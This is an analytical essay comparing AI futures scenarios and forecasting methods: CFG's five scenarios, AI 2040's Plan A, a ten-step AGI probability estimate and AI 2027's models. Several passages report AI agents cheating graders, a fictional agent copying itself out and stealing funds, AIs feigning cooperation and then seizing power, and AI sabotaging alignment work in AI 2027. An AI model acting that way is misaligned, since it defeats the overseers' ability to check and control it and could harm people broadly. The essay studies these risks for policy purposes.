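The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated AI development is. Özcan and colleagues admit that neither dimension is precisely defined, so the assumptions behind each scenario are a better guide to how the scenarios differ.

*Plateau* assumes that more computing power stops producing much better AI. Companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Progress stalls and investment dries up by late 2026. In one ending, a last giant training run disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap and useful AI keeps spreading. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model, a research group removes that model's safeguards, and hackers exploit it.

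In *Big AI*, agents become very capable but still need human supervision, and the main question is who controls them. Five American companies lock in their customers while the US restricts open-weight models. Europe either ends up with a competitive model of its own or depends on American firms that threaten to leave.

Unlike the other scenarios, *Diplomacy* includes an accident alarming enough to make governments cooperate. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer shuts it down. The US and China later agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models. If alignment research succeeds, an international licensing system follows. If it lags, both powers start to loosen the restrictions in 2031.

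*Arms Race* assumes that the US and Chinese governments both see AI as the key to military superiority and that neither can verify what the other is doing. The US starts a secret project in 2026, China steals the leading American company's models in 2027, and a crisis over Taiwan breaks out in 2028. The scenario ends either in war or, after a nuclear standoff, in an uneasy truce that Europeans monitor.

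*Take-off* is the intelligence explosion scenario, in which AI takes over its own development and nothing interrupts the feedback loop. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the overall speedup to 1.5-fold. Two years later, the leading American and Chinese companies have almost fully automated their research, and superintelligent systems are on sale by early 2029. One ending brings abundance in a society that AI largely runs. In the other, AI systems that had only pretended to cooperate seize power.

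In the *Take-off* story, training compute grows faster than the authors' own assumptions allow. They put the largest training run completed in 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations and assume growth of 3.5-fold a year in this scenario, slowing over time. Even without the slowdown, that gives about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, but the story has training budgets above 10²⁹ by that summer. The authors advise readers to compare trends across scenarios rather than rely on single figures.

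### One policy in five futures

A stress test checks whether a policy would still work in each future. In one ending of *Big AI*, the EU requires AI models developed with public money to be open-weight. A ministry could test that rule against all five scenarios.

The rule works well in *Plateau* as long as progress stays slow, because public services can adapt cheap models to local languages and keep sensitive data in-house. It looks worse in the other ending, where criminals use a powerful open-weight model that nobody can remove from the internet. In *Big AI*, the outcome depends on whether Europe has its own large data centres. If it does, a European company can train a competitive model, and customers can switch to it when an American firm leaves. If it doesn't, an American order that bars cloud companies from training large open-weight models leaves the EU with little to publish.

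In *Diplomacy*, the US and China agree to ban open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. A European rule that required the release of model weights, with no upper limit on training compute, would undercut that agreement. In *Arms Race*, the US and Chinese militaries could both use any model Europe released. In *Take-off*, terrorists use a Chinese open-weight model that lacks safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus. A European model might be too far behind by then to matter, but if it had kept up, the rule would force the EU to release a model just as dangerous.

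The EU could amend the rule to require open release only up to a capability limit that it reviews every year. It could also pay for its own computing capacity and strengthen cyber defences before each large release. With these changes, the rule does better in most of these futures, although an annual review would be far too slow in *Take-off*.

The scenarios already include European policies, so anyone testing one of those policies has to work out how the story would have gone without it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, avoids this problem by leaving British government intervention out of its scenarios.

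The Centre for Future Generations recommends some measures that would help in several futures, including more technical experts throughout government, foresight that combines scenarios with numerical projections, and faster ways to revise rules. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, long enough for most of the *Arms Race* scenario to happen. The think tank also wants stronger cyber defences and institutions that can absorb shocks to jobs, education and public information. The advice is sensible, but it suits every future partly because it is so general. Harder choices, such as where to set the limit on open release, still depend on which future occurs.

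### Equal space and equal likelihood

Five scenarios in the same format can look equally likely, as can the cells of a matrix. A reader who gives each scenario a 20% chance gives a 60% chance to AI greatly accelerating its own research, which happens in *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*. Nobody has argued for that figure, and it depends on how the team grouped its storylines. If the team had published the two endings of *Plateau* as separate scenarios, giving all six equal chances would lower the figure to 50%.

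The authors considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that lead to it, without ranking the scenarios by probability. This is reasonable for a stress test, since a low number would give officials an excuse to skip an uncomfortable scenario, but it does not help a ministry that has to divide a fixed budget.

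One of the authors' main conclusions is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely. They support it with evidence about existing AI, such as companies that refuse to hire people for work AI can do. The five scenarios add nothing to that evidence, because the authors chose them partly to provoke thought.

GO-Science, by contrast, states that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%.

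### The scenarios at the end of 2026

Only about a year and a half of each story can be compared with events so far, and the authors did not offer the stories as forecasts. *Plateau* has been the least accurate. In it, AI progress stalls and funding disappears by late 2026, but Epoch AI's figures from that November show model scores and computing capacity still rising. Part of its explanation for the stall was correct, since AI systems do cheat their graders. The Centre for Future Generations cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 tampered with timing functions to make its code look faster. But cheating has not stopped progress, though a plateau may still come later.

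*Take-off* came very close when it dated a leap in software engineering to February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. But it exaggerates what such agents can do. In the story, they solve in one pass software problems that once took teams of engineers days, which is well beyond what Opus 4.6's time horizon implies.

In *Arms Race*, the leading American company demonstrates a model in mid-2026 that finds unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, reports that people consider Anthropic's Mythos dangerous because it can identify such vulnerabilities and might enable mass cyberattacks. The secret government project that follows in *Arms Race* is harder to check, because officials and companies in the story deny that it exists.

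These matches count against *Plateau* but do little to distinguish between the faster scenarios, which all begin with rapid gains in coding. The accident in *Diplomacy* and the American restrictions in *Big AI* are set in 2027.

### AI 2040: a scenario as a recommendation

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike the earlier scenario, it describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

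The fullest summary of the plan is *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text and is therefore not an independent judge. The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. In the late 2020s, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit.
2. In the early 2030s, companies keep training better AI under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
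3. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at the level of the most brilliant humans. AI systems at that level work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watch them.
4. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows.

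The plan doesn't call for a longer delay, partly because treaties tend to collapse and partly because the US and China would probably fail to find some chips. The authors expect the two countries to find 98.5% of the chips, and estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But if software efficiency tripled every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent progress, then after just under four years 1.5% of the chips could do the work of the whole original stock. A secret project with few chips for experiments would presumably improve its software much more slowly, but it might steal or copy advances from the legal data centres.

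Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, which would make it a poor forecast. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. Neither estimate rules out Plan A as a recommendation, because an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. It should be judged by whether governments could carry it out, whether it would work, and whether the result would be good.

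The story is not evidence that the US government would carry out the plan, because the authors had that government make only good decisions. The other countries are supposed to behave realistically, so critics can test the claim that China would consent. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. In *Arms Race*, China does propose a pause, and the US refuses because nobody can verify it. While drafting, the AI Futures Project found that its US–China agreement came before the technology needed to verify it, so the authors added a crash programme to develop that technology. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing scenarios to find such problems, since many proposals fail when someone tries to describe a plausible world in which they help. The authors may have missed other obstacles. One reader commented on the announcement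 that a frightened US government might take over the AI companies, an outcome he could not find in the scenario.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on a discussion forum, separates reasons to think the plan would miss its authors' goals from reasons to think it would destroy things the critic values. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a more sympathetic review, doubts that the plan would lead to many AI systems of similar strength. The plan's authors expect this result, but the reviewer is only about 70% confident in it.

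The plan also depends on the prediction that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should not want the plan, and Alexander concedes much the same. In a world like *Plateau*, governments would pay for audits and guarded data centres, and accept years of delay, to prevent something that was not about to happen. Plan A fails the stress test in that world, so the case for adopting it depends on how likely that world is.

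## Multiplying the steps to transformative AGI by 2043

The European scenarios deliberately omit probabilities, so a ministry that wants to know how likely a world like *Plateau* is needs another source. One method is to list everything that must happen before AI can do most human work, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and arrives at 0.4%.

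### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability that two events both happen is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

Neither factor can exceed 1, so *A* and *B* together can't be more likely than *A* alone or, by the same argument with the letters swapped, *B* alone. A sequence of any length is therefore no more likely than its least likely step. A forecaster who gives one necessary step a 16% chance can't end up above 16% overall, however confident they are about the other steps. In psychological experiments, people often break this rule when a story is detailed.

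The second factor has to be the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% probability to each of two events, cheap AI and a huge increase in chip production. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If cheap AI would almost always lead investors to pay for more chip factories, the chance of both is close to 50%, and multiplying the two 50% figures gives only about half the correct answer.

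Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each of their estimates conditional on the earlier steps. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they explained that their 46% estimate for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. The formula above holds whether or not the events are independent. A commenter in the discussion objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, but that restriction applies only to unconditional probabilities.

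### The ten steps

The paper defines transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which it sets at $25 an hour. This is much stricter than the definition of *transformative AI*, which only has to change society. A superhuman AGI that is too expensive to run doesn't meet it, and neither does cheap AI that is bad at some jobs. In the discussion, Sanders said he expected AI to change life and work enormously, and that the pair would have given a higher probability for a looser definition, such as AI that more than doubles world output. The 0.4% forecast is therefore compatible with transformative AI arriving well before 2043.

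| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Square root of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 63% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 40% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Production of chips and power rises massively | 46% | 1.1% | 68% |
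| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 84% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% | 84% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% | 97% |

The estimate includes a step for learning because AGI could be invented too late to be trained by 2043. If researchers invented it in 2038, they would have five years to train it for nearly every job. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned quickly because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. Sanders doubted that thousands of copies of an AI could learn to teach swimming that way, since the lessons need real children.

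The 16% for running costs depends on how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated about a million arithmetic operations each time a synapse fires. Critics thought that was far too high, and Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower it by a factor of 10 or 100, which would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. The final product would then be between 0.65% and 0.9%, still below 1%.

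Small changes to every factor raise the product much more than a big change to one. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Replacing every factor with its square root instead, as in the last column, raises the product to about 6%, although no estimate moves by more than 24 percentage points. Even ten factors of 90% multiply to only 35%. A forecaster who accepts these ten steps and thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is more likely than not must give them an average probability of more than 93%.

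### What 2025 and 2026 changed

The forecast can fail before 2043 only if transformative AGI arrives early, but recent evidence affects several of the factors. The 60% probability for algorithms now looks too low. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and the record Epoch Capabilities Index score of November 2026 suggest that existing methods go further than many people expected in 2023. These results don't justify 100%, because OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

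The evidence on running costs also suggests a higher probability, at least for work done on a computer. Eight hours at $25 an hour cost $200, so at Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day's research, AI would meet the bar at any price below $400 per million tokens. A commenter pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than a person paid $25 an hour. It is less clear whether AI at such prices can do the whole job.

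The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing capacity supports a probability above 46% for the chips and power step. In the discussion, the paper's side considered a case where training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. If training runs grew at the same rate from the 2024 record of 4.6 × 10²⁶, they would reach the lower figure around 2034 and the upper one around 2046. Growth may not last that long, but better algorithms could reduce the operations needed.

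METR's and Epoch AI's measures mostly cover work done on a computer, so they are weak evidence about robots or about how fast AI could learn from slow, expensive feedback in the physical world. The 70% chance that regulation doesn't derail progress may even have fallen, since fears about models such as Anthropic's Mythos could lead to restrictions.

The chance of avoiding derailment by a disaster rises slightly as time passes. Together, the estimates for war, pandemic and depression give a 60% chance of avoiding derailment over the whole period. About a sixth of that period has passed without any of them stopping the growth of computing capacity. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding derailment in the remaining years is about 65%.

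Even raising the probabilities to 90% for algorithms, 50% for running costs and 80% for chips, with the others unchanged, brings the product to only about 3%. A reader who finds that absurdly low has reason to question the list of steps as well as the estimates.

### Steps that make up for one another

The longest critique in the forum discussion compares the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average. If each number has a 50% chance of being above its own average, requiring all five to be above average gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. The true chance is higher because the sum can be above average even when some of the numbers are low. For symmetric distributions, it is one half.

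Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, so progress in algorithms can partly make up for slower progress in chips. Suppose AGI needs a hundredfold improvement in the two combined. A forecaster who requires tenfold from each will miss a world in which algorithms improve fiftyfold and chips only twofold. Making the probabilities conditional does not fix this, because that world still fails the chip requirement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some trade-offs by combining hardware and software in their estimate of running costs and by considering a wide range of computing needs. The critic acknowledged part of this, but still couldn't tell what the separate 60% for algorithms was meant to measure.

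Other commenters argued that the later estimates weren't fully conditional on the earlier ones. The 30% risk from war comes largely from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But that estimate should assume the world has already scaled up chip production massively, perhaps in many countries. The paper's side called this a great criticism. The regulation estimate has a similar problem, since a world in which AI has advanced that far probably has light regulation. These corrections matter less than the objection about trade-offs, because removing all five derailments would only raise the product from 0.4% to 1.1%.

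The critic and Sanders agreed that their biggest difference was over how much AI would speed up its own development. The critic expected automated research to bring robots and cheap computing much sooner. Sanders argued that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, they would only do the work of 800, and would then be limited by their chips. He also thought that AGI as capable and as expensive as a human would change little at first, because the world already has millions of clever people whom AI companies choose not to hire. This is the compute bottleneck argument again, and it is far from settled. If AI does greatly speed up its own development, that alone would make most of the ten factors too low.

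### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to about 1.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, uses this forecast as its main example. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, while Silver's method implied 25% for the remaining two stages. The initial 2% may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only even odds at the next.

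The name covers several errors. People list too many stages, give each one too low a probability, and leave out other ways to reach the same result. Many are also reluctant to assign very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step event more than 11%, or a twenty-step event more than about 1%. Yudkowsky, whom the entry quotes, calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

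That goes too far, because companies routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the share who complete each step. A commenter in the forum discussion reported that this works much better than guessing the total. But companies can count how many visitors drop out at each step, and nobody has such counts for AGI. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low, though its author claims only 75% confidence in the argument as a whole.

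Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge and asked in the paper whether their framework was a trick. They answered that many more paths fail than succeed. This is true, but the number of paths matters less than how likely each one is. Trump won the nomination even though he had far more ways to lose it. Their 41% forecast for 2100 is a better defence, because it shows that the framework doesn't push every answer towards zero.

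They also asked critics which alternative routes the paper had missed. One commenter named three: an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that makes the key breakthroughs itself, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. They replied to the commenter that including such routes was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

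The 5% figures were only an illustration, and this kind of argument can also be abused. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overrates many separate routes can make almost anything look likely. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 2%, that chance is only 33%.

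### A tree with AND and OR

Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants use *fault trees*, which can show both necessary steps and alternative routes. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for a disaster caused by superintelligence, rather than for the arrival of AGI. They gave it no probabilities because they thought too many of the values were uncertain.

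An AND gate near the top of their tree requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, people build an AI that can improve itself, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Further down, OR gates add alternatives. For example, people could build the self-improving AI with a new design, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way. The brain emulation route has its own AND gate, which requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

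With invented numbers, that part of the tree might look like this:

| Route | Steps that must all succeed | Probability of the route |
|---|---|---|
| New design | A single estimate | 30% |
| Whole brain emulation | Scan 50%, translate 50%, run 40% | 10% |
| Anything else | A single estimate | 5% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 40%, compared with 30% for the new design alone and 10% for brain emulation alone. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they need the same funding, the combined chance is lower, but it can't fall below the 30% of the most likely route. It can't exceed 45%, the sum of the three individual chances, in any case.

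Confusing an AND gate with an OR gate can change the result more than a wrong probability estimate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate the condition with *and*. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment has a 75% chance of failing under OR and a 25% chance under AND. Elsewhere in the tree, they didn't know whether several safety measures were all necessary or one would be enough, so they labelled the gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

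Alternative routes help less when they share a step. If every route in the small tree also needed a massive increase in chip production, which has a probability of 46%, the total would drop from 40% to 18%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI requires low running costs, and work such as building houses will need robots of some kind, but a sufficiently good algorithm might do without faster learning and more chips. With the paper's 16% for running costs and 60% for robots, no number of alternative routes could lift the total above about 10% unless they also made AI cheaper to run or robots easier to build, and automated research might do both.

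## AI 2027 and the models behind it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4% partly because they expected AI to do little to speed up its own development. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, starts from the opposite expectation. It describes, month by month, how AI that automates AI research could go from clumsy assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Much of the debate since then has been about the accompanying calculations and their purpose.

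The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a shorter scenario in 2021. He worked on AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

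### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they are too unreliable to become popular. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company does a week and a half's work in one week. Late that year, a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

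In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and starts to merge its companies' research in mid-2026. In February 2027 it steals the trained parameters of Agent-2, the OpenBrain model that has tripled the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. A spy or careless employee provides access, about 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of the model, and the operation takes less than two hours.

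Two breakthroughs follow in March. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", instead of in English. These lists carry far more information than text, but researchers can't read them. The other is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, for example by letting it think for longer, then trains a new model to give answers of that quality directly. The result is Agent-3, a *superhuman coder*. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Overall research progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because faster coding doesn't remove the other bottlenecks.

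Over the rest of 2027, AI takes over the remaining research and its goals drift from those of its developers. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland summarised what happens next. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. China is only a few months behind. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down.

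In the *race* ending, AI development continues. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and governments and companies hand it more and more decisions because it is so capable. Robots build more robots in 2028. The United States and China agree to run a joint AI that is supposed to serve both countries, but both sides' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

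In the *slowdown* ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer development method. Alexander describes developers returning to models that reason in English, so that weaker AI systems can monitor them. The American AI turns out to be aligned, and a similar deal with China ends well.

The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the slowdown ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending in which alignment took much longer than a few months to solve, but Lifland told AXRP that they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic. Even in the slowdown ending, the company can't be sure that its alignment work has succeeded, so the ending isn't a recommendation. The authors say they aimed for predictive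 accuracy in both endings.

### How the authors wrote it

Work began in early 2024. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time through to the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and received comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AI might develop, and security.

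A detailed story is unlikely to come true in every detail because the probabilities of its steps multiply, and the AI 2027 team accepted this. For example, Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team forced themselves to name a specific set of goals for the AI, although he recalled giving that set only a 10% or 20% chance.

Choosing the most likely event every month would also have left out surprises. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month would never be chosen, yet it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. The authors tried to include enough surprises, but Lifland thinks in hindsight that they included too few.

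The scenario uses 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI when the project began. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. By publication his median had moved to 2028, while Lifland's was around 2031. They kept 2027 because moving the whole story would have taken a lot of work and wouldn't have changed its implications.

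*AI 2027* describes 2027 as the *modal* year, meaning the most likely one. A forecaster might give 5% to 2025, 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 42% thinly over later years. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the cumulative probability would not pass 50% until 2029. A footnote explained this from the start, but many readers took the title as the authors' central estimate, and in November 2025 the team added a clarification to the top of the page.

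### The timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. They define it as AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 agents for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates, so the document contained a dissent from the beginning:

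| Median year (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The time horizon model extends METR's trend to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts in March 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years of working time because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real ones, while Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. Reaching Lifland's target takes about 16 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's takes 10.

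At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that means a wait of about six years for Lifland and under four for Jurkovic. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The waits would then be about 37 and 29 months. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also assumes that AI speeds up research along the way, which makes every date earlier.

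Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks and gaps model. This begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI agents with human experts. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on five of its seven tasks. They then list what such an AI would still lack, estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, and add them up:

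| Gap, in months (medians) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

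FutureSearch expected the problem of longer tasks to take less time than the other two forecasters did, but its overall estimates are longer because it doubted that skill on tidy test problems would carry over to real work. RE-Bench, for instance, lets agents check their scores at any time. The agents in METR's study did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so they probably lose more than humans do when no score is available. FutureSearch's account, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, adds that even a well-defined project requires a team of agents to choose an approach, divide up the work and combine the results. Naam's later comparison of test results with real research supports FutureSearch's doubt that test skill would carry over.

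Another critique, *Comments on AI 2027*, questions the whole method because forecasters who list the gaps between a benchmark and a real job tend to discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. A reply argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The "anything else" row is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps. Jurkovic gave it three months and FutureSearch almost fifteen, but they could not have used data to determine which estimate was right.

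### The takeoff model

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long superintelligence would take from there. They also assume that the company's computing power for training does not increase, so all progress comes from better software. For each milestone, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI. They also estimate a *progress multiplier*, which is how many weeks of unaided algorithmic progress a company makes in one week with AI.

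| Milestone | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone without AI (median) | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
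| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

The multiplier rises gradually between milestones. If it grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, from 25 to 250, the 19 years of human research take under four months. By the same calculation, all 118 years in the table take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of roughly a year, with superintelligence arriving in April 2028, a few months later than in the story.

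The forecasters' 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Their 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so they hardly know how difficult that step is. The scenario had to give a date, however, and readers remember December 2027 better than they remember a range.

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder comes from breaking research into parts. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster while people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. With no other gains, research would go five times as fast only if coding had previously taken up about 80% of the time. They also count indirect gains, such as more freedom to change priorities between projects. The multiplier of 25 relies largely on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Alexander reports in Astral Codex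 Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that most researchers expected AI helpers to make their work "somewhat faster" if computing power stayed the same. He argues that such small gains compound, but the answers as he reports them are weak support for a factor of 25.

*AI 2027 Is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, the same point Thorstad took from Aghion. An AI 2027 author replied that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities. A superhuman AI researcher must therefore be excellent even at the tasks that would otherwise hold it back. This answers the objection for labour, but it makes the milestone harder to reach. It also doesn't make experiments run faster, and Whitfill and Wu found only weak evidence on how much that matters.

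### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the timelines model. The critique covers the model's equations and code, and most of the objections are to its structure rather than to the numbers chosen as inputs.

The superexponential curve was the main target. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take

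*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 10*T*. With *T* at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, and this date doesn't depend on where the horizon starts. The following table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's requirement of 10 working years from three starting points:

| Horizon in March 2025 | Doublings needed | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
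|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would thus become a superhuman coder just eight months later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond starting point in the authors' full simulation, which still gave 2026 as the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder. The date depends instead on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With 5%, the time horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 15%, after 30. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure and no specific justification for it.

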